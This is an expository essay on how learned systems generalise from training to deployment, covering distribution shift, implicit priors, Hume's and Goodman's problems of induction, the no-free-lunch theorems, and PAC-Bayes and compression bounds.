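# How learned systems generalise from training to deployment when no prior over environments is specified

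## Training, deployment and the gap between them

In machine learning, generalisation means that a rule learned from one set of cases also works on cases outside that set. A spam filter built from last year's mail has to sort this year's, and a robot trained in simulation has to walk on a real floor. During training, an algorithm fits the system to data, and deployment is the use of the system afterwards. Developers can sample only some of the conditions the system will meet, and they can rarely say how probable the rest are. Learned systems often work in deployment anyway, but sometimes they fail badly after excellent results in training.

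### Hypotheses and risk

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, start with the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer tastes some papayas and records the results, which form the training sample. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule from inputs to outputs, in this case from colour and softness to "tasty" or "not tasty". The *environment* is whatever produces the inputs, consequences and rewards that a learner meets. Here it is the island, represented by a probability distribution over papayas that the learner does not know. This is the training distribution, $P$.

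The *risk* of a hypothesis $h$ under $P$ is its expected error on a random case from $P$. For a yes-or-no question, that is the probability of a wrong answer:

$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Without knowing $P$, the learner cannot compute this number, but it can compute the *empirical risk* $\hat{R}(h)$, the fraction of the training sample that $h$ gets wrong.

The two are connected by the assumption that each training example is drawn from $P$ independently of the others. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Under this assumption, a larger sample tends to match $P$ more closely, though it can still be unrepresentative by chance. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty and the newcomer happens to pick only bad ones, the rule "no papaya is tasty" has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of 70%.

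A rule can also fail without bad luck. One such rule looks up each papaya in the notes, repeats the recorded verdict if it finds an exact match, and otherwise answers "not tasty". Its empirical risk is zero on every possible sample. If half of all papayas are tasty and no two share exactly the same colour and softness, its risk is one half, the same as guessing at random. This is *overfitting*, because the rule fits the sample but contains no information about the island's other papayas.

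### Three parts of the error in deployment

Now let the system leave the island. The deployment distribution, $Q$, generates the cases it meets in use, and $Q$ may differ from $P$. The risk that matters to users is $R_Q(h)$, and it splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(h) = \hat{R}(h) + \big[R_P(h) - \hat{R}(h)\big] + \big[R_Q(h) - R_P(h)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of its training examples, 3% of fresh cases from $P$, and 15% of cases in deployment.

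| Part of the error | Size in the invented example | Theory that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training sample | 1 point | Approximation and optimisation: does a well-fitting rule exist, and does training find it? |
| Gap from the sample to fresh data from $P$ | 2 points | Statistical learning theory |
| Gap from $P$ to $Q$ | 12 points | Theory of distribution shift |

The middle gap is the home ground of classical theory, which bounds it by comparing the size of the sample with the range of hypotheses that the learner could have chosen. Bounds on the last gap exist too, but they need some assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats that last term as the price of changing distributions, and points out that even a rule with tiny risk under $P$ can fail under $Q$. More data from $P$ will shrink the 2 points. It may do nothing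 for the 12. (The last term can also be negative, if deployment happens to be easier than training.)

The split holds for any hypothesis and any pair of distributions, but its middle figure, $R_P(h)$, is hard to estimate in practice. Researchers estimate it on a held-out test set, which is no longer fresh data if they consult it repeatedly while tuning their models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the larger collection, ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They considered whether the drop came from chance in drawing the new images, earlier tuning to the old test set, or a difference between the two distributions. Chance could not explain it, because with 10,000 new images a 95% confidence interval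 extends at most about one point either way. Tuning fitted the pattern poorly, because later models had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set but lost less accuracy than earlier ones. That left a difference in distribution, even though the new test sets were designed to avoid one.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the probabilities that generate the training data and those that generate the deployment data. Cases from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution*, and cases from a different one are *out-of-distribution*. The probability of an input $x$ together with its label $y$ factors as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep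 Learning*, gives a simple example of each kind of shift.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change while $P(y \mid x)$, the rule from input to label, stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be used on cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat".

Under *label shift*, the frequency of the labels changes while $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease spreads, more people have it but the symptoms of those who have it stay the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. The probability that someone with the symptom has the disease is about 8% when 1% of the population is sick, and rises to about 69% when 20% is. A diagnostic rule that learned the 8% figure before the outbreak would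 send many sick people home after it.

*Concept shift* changes $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, Americans in different regions use different words for soft drinks, so a system that learned the word used in one region will get it wrong in another.

Zhao describes the most common mistake as naming the shift without checking that the supposedly stable factor really is stable. Knowing the kind of shift may not help much either. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would separate sick from healthy among real patients. Such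 features, called *shortcuts*, predict well in training, but their link to the correct answer can break in deployment. The textbook describes this case as extreme covariate shift, which the usual methods probably could not correct.

### Agents and what can shift for them

Predicting a papaya's taste does not change the papaya, but many predictions do affect their subjects. In an example from the same textbook, a lender's data link Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts to approve loans by footwear, applicants catch on and all wear Oxfords, which does not make them more creditworthy. Such feedback is normal for an *agent*, a system that acts repeatedly and encounters the results of its own actions.

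The standard model of an agent's environment is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of

- a set of states $s$, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state after an action;
- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which attaches a number to each step;
- a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states.

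"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the earlier history. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total reward along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return. Often the agent cannot see the state $s$ directly and instead receives an observation $o$, such as a camera image, with probability $p(o \mid s)$. Its policy must then choose actions based on what the agent has observed so far. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents in this setting by trial and reward.

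Each ingredient can change between training and deployment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A new city changes the starting states. Weather and time of day change the observations, because they change how the same street looks. A different road surface changes the dynamics (the transition probabilities), so the car stops later after the same braking. A new destination changes the reward.

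*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds the machinery that runs the policy to the components that can change, because rounding a network's numbers to suit cheaper hardware can alter its actions. Experiments in a small grid world, together with published benchmarks, showed that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component had changed, so a method's success under new lighting is poor evidence of how well it will handle new road surfaces.

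On their account, a shift is a change in the process that generates the data, whether or not the data look different. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent keeps seeing new scenes, but nothing has shifted. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted. A shift can also leave the data looking the same at first. For example, an agent might start on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, with a camera that shows the true side. If the two probabilities are swapped and the camera image is mirrored, the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so its first observations don't reveal the change. The change may become apparent only when the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

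Kirk and colleagues extend the model from one environment to a collection. A *context* $c$, such as the random seed that generates a video game level, determines everything about the environment except the available actions, and a distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each context. In Procgen, a suite of such games, researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels and test it on the full range that the generator can produce. The three-part split still applies, with levels in place of examples. An agent may perform below the optimum on its 200 training levels, worse on unseen levels from the same generator, and worse still in a setting that the generator never produces, as when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world.

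### Priors, specified and implicit

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over another that fits the training data equally well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that "1, 2 → 3" is a valid string and asked what else might be valid. One learner takes the pattern to be counting and offers "3, 4 → 5". Another could take it to be addition and offer "3, 4 → 7". Both have the same evidence, so their answers differ because of their inductive biases. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the usual argument that learners need such a bias to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who made it in 1980, and stresses how limited this sense of the word is.

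An inductive bias can restrict which hypotheses are considered at all. The newcomer might decide before tasting anything to consider only rules that call a papaya tasty when its colour and softness both fall within certain ranges. A bias can also be a matter of degree, which is naturally expressed as a *prior*, a weighting of hypotheses or environments fixed before the data are seen. Suppose that counting starts with a weight of 0.9 and addition with 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating such weights, multiplies each by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. If both hypotheses gave the data a probability of 1, the ratio stays at nine to one, and more data will not change it until the two hypotheses make different predictions for some example.

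Some priors are specified explicitly, as when a statistician writes down a distribution over hypotheses or the designers of Procgen decide that every level seed is equally likely. Usually nobody specifies a prior over the rules a neural network might learn, but its training still favours some rules over others. A learner's *implicit prior* is the weighting over rules that results from its architecture, training method or data.

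Random starting weights can give a network a prior that nobody specified. An engineer picks a distribution for the network's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, often for numerical convenience. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute some function from inputs to outputs, and many settings compute the same one. Functions that many settings produce come up often, and others hardly ever do. So the engineer has also fixed a distribution over functions, probably without looking at it. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov call this division of probability among functions "inductive bias" in 2020 work that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) examines later work by Mingard and colleagues, who studied this distribution for a network computing simple true-or-false functions.

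Architecture and starting weights are hard to separate as sources of inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that different architectures learned differently from random starting weights, but that these differences shrank, and in some cases vanished, when the starting weights came from earlier training on related tasks. Similarly, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* notes that a language model already trained on a vast body of text approaches a new task with different inductive biases from an untrained network.

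Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that every kind of learning system depends on prior assumptions, but that this dependence can be seen and measured only in some kinds. They also argue that every known fix for neural networks' failures outside their training data relies on a person building structure into the architecture in advance, such as a symmetry of the problem, and works only where that structure is right.

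Procgen's designers could state $p(c)$ because they wrote the generator. Nobody has a generator for roads, patients or the requests that people will type into a chatbot next year. If nobody specified a prior over environments, what takes its place, and is that substitute justified? Experiments can go a long way towards answering the first question, which is about mechanism. Answering the second requires a reason to expect that the preferences a system has in effect will suit the environments it will meet, and even a complete account of the mechanism might not provide one. The start-up's classifier would also have had an inductive bias, which could have led it to classify by age when trained on students and elderly patients.

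## Why data alone cannot justify a prediction

People most often trust a learner on new cases because it has done well on earlier ones. This trust depends on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, which philosophers were trying to justify long before anyone built a learning machine.

### Hume's problem of induction

*Induction* is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that even when two things have always gone together, we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects outside our experience. The reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes this sentence as the precursor to the mathematical results below.

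Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reconstruct Hume's argument about induction. Its premise is that all inductive inferences rely on the principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because a world in which the sun has risen every day so far but does not rise tomorrow contains no contradiction. Nor can logic establish the weaker claim that the sun will probably rise, because a world where induction usually fails contains no contradiction either.

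Experience cannot justify the principle that nature is uniform either. The argument that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It relies on the principle it is meant to support, so it gives no reason to anyone who doubts that principle.

A learning algorithm's track record has the same weakness. The blog post *Do you believe in induction?* argues that researchers run experiments because they care about the problems they meet, not every conceivable problem. But it concedes that success on the last 100 learning problems may give no information about the next one.

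### Goodman's grue

Even if we grant Hume's principle, it does not determine what we should predict, because the observed cases resemble one another in many ways. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1954 with the invented word *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

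Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, and each extends a perfect past regularity. They disagree about an emerald that miners first dig up in 2031, which should be green on one hypothesis and blue on the other. (No emerald has to change colour for the grue hypothesis to be true.)

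Goodman argued that we cannot justify choosing "green" over "grue" by its simplicity, because which word looks simpler depends on the language we start with. "Green" looks simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman also defined *bleen*, which describes an object if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

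So "choose the hypothesis with the shortest description" selects green in our vocabulary and grue in theirs. The rule gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen a vocabulary, and observing more emeralds cannot settle that choice. Preferring hypotheses that depend on fewer features would also favour green, but only after someone had listed the features. Likewise, if an engineer gave a learning system a column headed "grue" in place of the colour column, the system would predict blue emeralds in 2031.

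Goodman's answer was to look for what makes some words *projectable*, or fit to carry over from old cases to new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this issue does not arise for the no-free-lunch theorems, which cover every rule for making predictions from data, whether or not anyone would call it inductive.

### Two no-free-lunch theorems

"No free lunch" refers to a family of results about learners in general. Two of them matter most here, and people often treat them as one result.

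Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured error only on inputs outside the training sample. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and let $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives the wrong label to an input that is not in the sample $S$. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution over labellings, under which every way of labelling $X$ is equally probable. Then for every learner $A$, every distribution over inputs and every sample size smaller than the number of inputs,

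$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[R_{\text{new}}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $f$ is the true labelling and $A(S)$ is the hypothesis the learner outputs. Wolpert's version also allows noisy labels, and the average is still one half.

A case with three inputs is enough to show why. Suppose that papayas on the newcomer's island come in three sizes, and that size settles the taste. The newcomer has tried a small one and a medium one, and both were tasty. Two labellings are still possible:

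| Small | Medium | Large (not yet tried) | Error of a learner that answers "tasty" | Error of a learner that answers "not tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 0 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | not tasty | 1 | 0 |
| | | *average* | ½ | ½ |

The learner has the same data in both rows, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is right in exactly one, for an average error of one half. A learner that answers "tasty" with probability $p$ has expected errors of $1-p$ and $p$, which also average one half. Each of the three other possible results of the two tastings also leaves two completions, so the average error over all eight labellings is one half.

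The same argument works for any number of inputs. For any unseen input, the possible labellings form pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction for both and is wrong in exactly one. Its error rate on that input, averaged over all labellings, is therefore one half, and the same is true of any average over unseen inputs.

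Some consequences look absurd. Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by *cross-validation*: they hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst one. Each procedure turns data into a hypothesis, so each is a learner, and under $U$ they have the same average error on unseen inputs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors who design algorithms for one problem after another, with Professor Smith usually beating Professor Jones. Under $U$, predicting from this record that Smith will keep winning has the same average error as predicting that Jones will now start winning.

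The equality holds only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that it fails for other measures, such as squared error. For example, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every case, while one that always answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. But the first learner's advantage comes from hedging, which requires no data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook contains a different theorem, whose statement involves no distribution over labellings. Take any learner for yes-or-no questions, and any sample size $m$ smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution $D$ over labelled examples such that

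- some hypothesis has a risk of zero under $D$;
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's hypothesis after $m$ examples from $D$ has a risk of at least 1/8.

Every learner does badly on some task where another learner, one that already favoured the right hypothesis, would succeed. Hirata (2025) formalised this theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, an entry in a public archive of computer-checked proofs.

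The proof uses $2m$ equally probable inputs. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of them unseen, and by the pairing argument the learner gets half of those wrong on average over all labellings. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected risk must be at least 1/4 on some labelling. Let $q$ be the probability that the risk on that labelling is at least 1/8. The expected risk is then at most $q + (1-q)/8$. Since the expected risk is at least 1/4, $q$ must be at least 1/7.

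This proof uses the uniform average only to find one bad labelling. The theorem therefore doesn't assume that all labellings are equally probable, unlike the claim that all learners are equally good.

Wolpert's decision to measure error only on unseen inputs is also disputed. Baxter (2019, written in 1999) showed that the theorem applies only where the training and test distributions do not overlap, and argued that such cases have little relevance to machine learning. They are relevant to deployment, though, where a system trained on photographs may be given cartoons. Leaving out the seen inputs can also make little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where all combinations are equally common. With fewer than a million training examples, including the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

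### What the uniform distribution assumes

Treating all labellings as equally probable is itself a prior, and a strange one. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that learning is impossible under it. Observations never change the probability of a label for an input the learner has not seen. If papayas came in a million and one sizes and a learner had found a million of them tasty, the probability that the last size was tasty would still be one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a proof that all learners do equally well in such a world has little significance for ours.

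Wolpert has two replies. One is that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing learners and does not recommend believing in it. His more general result concerns any distribution over labellings. In a slightly simplified form, the expected error on unseen inputs after sample $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}\mid S]=\sum_{h}\sum_{f}P(h\mid S)\;P(f\mid S)\;C(f,h,S)$$

where $P(h\mid S)$ describes the learner, $P(f\mid S)$ describes the world, and $C(f,h,S)$ is the error of $h$ on unseen inputs when $f$ is the true labelling. A learner does well if the hypotheses it favours match the labellings that are probable in its world. It is therefore not enough to reply that the real world is not uniform, since a non-uniform world could favour anti-cross-validation. Even the observation that real data are far more compressible than random labellings helps only a learner whose preferences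 suit that kind of regularity.

Wolpert's other reply is that learners are again equal on average if we average over all possible priors, so a learner that does better under some priors does worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this repeats the unsupported assumption one level up, by giving every prior equal weight. They also see no reason to think that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution. In their view, Wolpert needed to defend the uniform distribution and did not. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it does not affect the textbook theorem, and a learner still needs to suit the environment it is used in.

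### Are most possible worlds friendly to induction?

The philosopher Roger White defended induction in 2015 by claiming that far more possible sequences of events are friendly to induction than unfriendly. Schurz (2019) replied in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* by counting the sequences.

Any method for predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, however refined, fails on some sequence. Suppose a method predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, choosing 1 at the start and in ties. It is always right on 1111… and always wrong on 0101…, where the opposite method, which predicts the rarer digit and chooses 0 at the start and in ties, is always right. A more refined method predicts that each pair of digits will repeat the previous pair. If its opening guess is "01", it predicts 0101… perfectly but gets every digit of 10011001… wrong.

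Schurz shows that a method's successes and failures balance exactly across all possible binary sequences. For any fixed method, each pattern of hits and misses arises from exactly one sequence, so the number of sequences of length $n$ on which the method is right exactly $k$ times is $\binom{n}{k}$. For example, induction, its opposite, and always predicting 1 each get eight or more predictions right on 56 of the 1,024 sequences of length ten.

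White also allowed a method to withhold a prediction. Schurz scores that as half a success. The counts can then differ between methods, but the average score is still one half. One reading of White's claim remains open, namely that more sequences suit at least one inductive method in a family than suit at least one of the opposite methods. Schurz conjectures that this is false too but has no proof. Even if it were true, a forecaster could not use it, because no single method succeeds on every sequence that suits some member of the family.

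The counting above gives each sequence the same weight. Suppose we instead treat the papayas as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and give every possible bias the same weight. Then "tasty, tasty, tasty" has probability 1/4 and "tasty, tasty, not tasty" has probability 1/12, so after two tasty sizes the third is tasty with probability 3/4. This is an instance of Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next trial succeeds after $k$ successes in $n$ trials. Both priors are "uniform", but learning is impossible under the first and easy under the second. Schurz sees no objective reason to prefer either, and looks for a different kind of justification in meta-induction, which weights rival forecasters by their past success.

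### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald avoid asking for a general guarantee that the world suits our learning algorithms. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a mistake in Hume's premise. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Someone forecasting a harvest relies on beliefs about crops and weather, not on the uniformity of nature in general.

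In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner is a function of the data alone, $A(S)$. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms instead have the form $A(S,\mathcal{F})$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is a *model* that contains the user's assumptions about the problem. Such an algorithm makes no prediction until someone supplies $\mathcal{F}$, so the fair test is how well it does with the model it receives.

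Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Its model is a class $\mathcal{F}$ of hypotheses, from which it picks the one with the fewest errors on the sample. For a finite class and $n$ independent examples from any distribution $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(A(S,\mathcal{F}))\big]-\min_{h\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(h)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, ERM's expected risk is within 1.9 percentage points of the best in the class if the class has 1,000 hypotheses, and within 2.6 points if it has a million. Anti-ERM, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, comes equally close to the worst in the class. Given the class, this is a clear reason to prefer ERM.

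The same reasoning separates cross-validation from its opposite. In a simplified version that splits the data once and trains each of $k$ algorithms on half of it, the chosen algorithm's expected risk is at most $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ above that of the best one. In Bayesian learning the model is a prior, and a person whose beliefs match that prior must also expect its predictions to do best.

ERM has this guarantee under every distribution, yet it ties with anti-ERM in Wolpert's average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that under the uniform distribution, when the sample is large enough for the bound to be tight, the best and worst hypotheses in the class can both be expected to have errors close to one half. ERM still finds nearly the best hypothesis, but that hypothesis does little better than random guessing. Using every possible labelling as the class does not solve the problem. That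 class would have $2^{|X|}$ members, and even with as many examples as there are inputs, the bound would allow an excess risk of 59 points, which is more than the excess risk of guessing at random.

This answer justifies a method for someone who already has a good model, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the guarantee does not show that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a good hypothesis. If an engineer chose $\mathcal{F}$ because similar classes worked on similar problems, that choice was itself an induction. Its assumptions also need justification, and this regress can continue indefinitely. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than Hume's circle, because each assumption is at least specific enough to test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter. They say the regress soon leads outside machine learning and back to the original problem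 of induction.

The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent draws from $P$, and it applies only to risk under $P$. The start-up with the blood test could have been fully justified in using ERM and still have learned a rule that was useless for real patients.

Deep neural networks fit the scheme less well, because it is hard to separate the method from the model. Wolpert argued in an early paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who uses back-propagation, the standard way of fitting a network to data, implicitly makes an assumption about the physical universe. A user of ERM can at least write down the class and ask whether it suits the problem, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a user of a deep network may have no clearly stated model to defend.

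## What priors do in learning theory

It is possible to prove results about a deep network's errors without being able to state the assumptions built into it. The proof needs a prior, but only to divide an allowance for error among hypotheses. Nobody has to believe this prior, and a poor choice weakens the result only to a limited extent. In other parts of learning theory, a prior is a belief about which environments are likely, and it determines the learner's predictions and actions. An agent that acts on a poor prior of this kind may never recover.

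### A prior as an accounting device

Take one hypothesis $h$, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Its empirical risk on $n$ independent examples is an average of independent errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that it comes out misleadingly low:

$$\Pr\big[R_P(h) \ge \hat{R}(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Out of a million worthless rules, a few will fit the sample by luck, and a learner that looks for a good fit will pick one of them. So we need a guarantee that covers every hypothesis the learner might have picked.

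Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a short proof of one. List the hypotheses and give each a weight $w(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Let $\delta$ be the total probability of failure we will accept, and give each hypothesis the share $w(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = w(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives each hypothesis its own margin. The probability that at least one hypothesis exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

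$$R_P(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{w(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

This is the *countable-hypothesis bound*, and the weights are its prior. If $M$ hypotheses share the weight equally, $\ln \frac{1}{w(h)}$ is $\ln M$. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes this term as the amount added to the bound for having to learn which of the $M$ is best. If the weights are unequal, the term is smaller for hypotheses with more weight.

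One way to set the weights is by length of description. Write each hypothesis as a string of bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another, and give a hypothesis with a string of $C$ bits the weight $2^{-C}$. In such a code, the weights never add up to more than 1. Suppose that a trained model compresses to 10,000 bits, that it had one million training examples, and that $\delta$ is 0.05. The margin is then

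$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{2{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.059$$

With 95% confidence, the model's risk is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. For the papaya rule that looks up every verdict in a notebook, the margin is much wider. If half of a million papayas were tasty, the verdicts alone take about a million bits, and the margin is 59 points. This gives no useful guarantee, which is the correct result because the rule's true risk is 50%.

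The proof does not require the prior to be true. Wilson points out that the prior may leave out the correct rule, and that the training method need not use the prior. A poorly chosen prior widens the margin but does not invalidate the bound. For example, if encoding the same model took 40,000 bits, the margin would be 11.8 points.

But someone must fix the prior before seeing the data. If the newcomer tasted a million papayas and only then put all the prior's weight on the notebook rule, the formula would give a margin of 0.12 points, even though the rule does no better than guessing.

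### Networks that can memorise random labels

The list of hypotheses has to be countable, but many natural classes are not. For example, there are uncountably many rules that label a papaya as tasty when its colour and softness both fall within certain ranges. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a theory for such classes based on measuring their flexibility instead of counting their members. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number $d$ such that, for some set of $d$ inputs, the class contains a hypothesis for each of the $2^d$ ways to label them.

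Each papaya rule calls a papaya tasty if it falls inside a particular rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 4. If four papayas sit at the corners of a diamond, a rectangle can enclose any selection of them and leave out the rest. No set of five papayas allows this, because a rectangle that encloses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also enclose any others.

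For a class of VC dimension $d$, the gap between risk and empirical risk is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln n}{n}}$$

The bound is the same for every hypothesis in the class, so it depends on what the class could fit and not on which hypothesis the learner found. Wilson recounts the best-known demonstration that this is a problem for neural networks. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted those labels, yet networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were correct. If a network can fit every labelling of its $n$ training images, $d$ is at least $n$ and the expression above exceeds 1. The bound is then *vacuous*, because it allows an error rate of over 100%. *Rademacher complexity*, a related measure, is the ability of a class to fit random labels, so bounds based on it fail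 for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal sense in which such large models are simple. They also proposed rejecting any measure of generalisation that gives the same result for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels.

The countable-hypothesis bound passes this test because its margin depends on the individual hypothesis. A network that has memorised $n$ random labels from ten categories must contain about 3.3 bits of information per image, so its margin is at least $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}$, or 107 points, however large $n$ is. A network trained on real labels may compress to far fewer bits, which would give it a smaller margin. Wilson cites work by Dziugaite and Roy, also from 2017, that found a meaningful bound for handwritten digits with correct labels and a vacuous one when the labels were noisy.

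Dziugaite and Roy used a *PAC-Bayes* bound. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Such bounds extend the sharing-out argument to any set of hypotheses, including continuous ones. The learner ends with a distribution $\rho$ over hypotheses in place of a single one, and the bound covers their average risk. As Alquier explains, the term for the number of hypotheses generally gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a countable list is

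$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,w) = \sum_h \rho(h)\,\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{w(h)}$$

This divergence is small if $\rho$ stays close to the prior. Suppose the 10,000-bit model has $2^{4000}$ neighbours, each with the same prior weight and about the same training error, perhaps because small changes to its parameters hardly affect its predictions. Spreading $\rho$ evenly over them reduces the divergence from 10,000 bits to 6,000, and the margin from 5.9 points to about 4.6.

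*Compression bounds* use the length of a description directly. The shortest possible description of $h$ has length $K(h)$, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, defined as the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces $h$. No algorithm can compute $K(h)$ in general, but the size of any compressed file that decompresses to $h$ gives an upper limit, and the bound needs only that. Wilson's recipe is to train the model by any method, measure its training error, compress the model, and put the file size into the formula. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used this approach on a network with millions of parameters and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories on which random guessing has a 90% error rate. They proved that the network's error is at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

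### Soft biases

Based on these bounds, Wilson recommends a large class of hypotheses with a *soft* bias, which favours some hypotheses but rules none out. The VC bound suggests a hard restriction instead, keeping the class small.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$ to data. A hard restriction might exclude powers above $x^2$. The soft version allows high powers but adds a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, with $\gamma > 1$, so higher powers incur larger penalties. Points on a straight line produce a straight line, and the fit uses higher powers as needed for more complicated data. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with unpenalised ones of orders 2 and 15 on three target curves of varying complexity. The penalised one did at least as well as the others at every sample size. A penalised polynomial of order 150 can fit pure noise perfectly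 and still produce sensible curves for structured data, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

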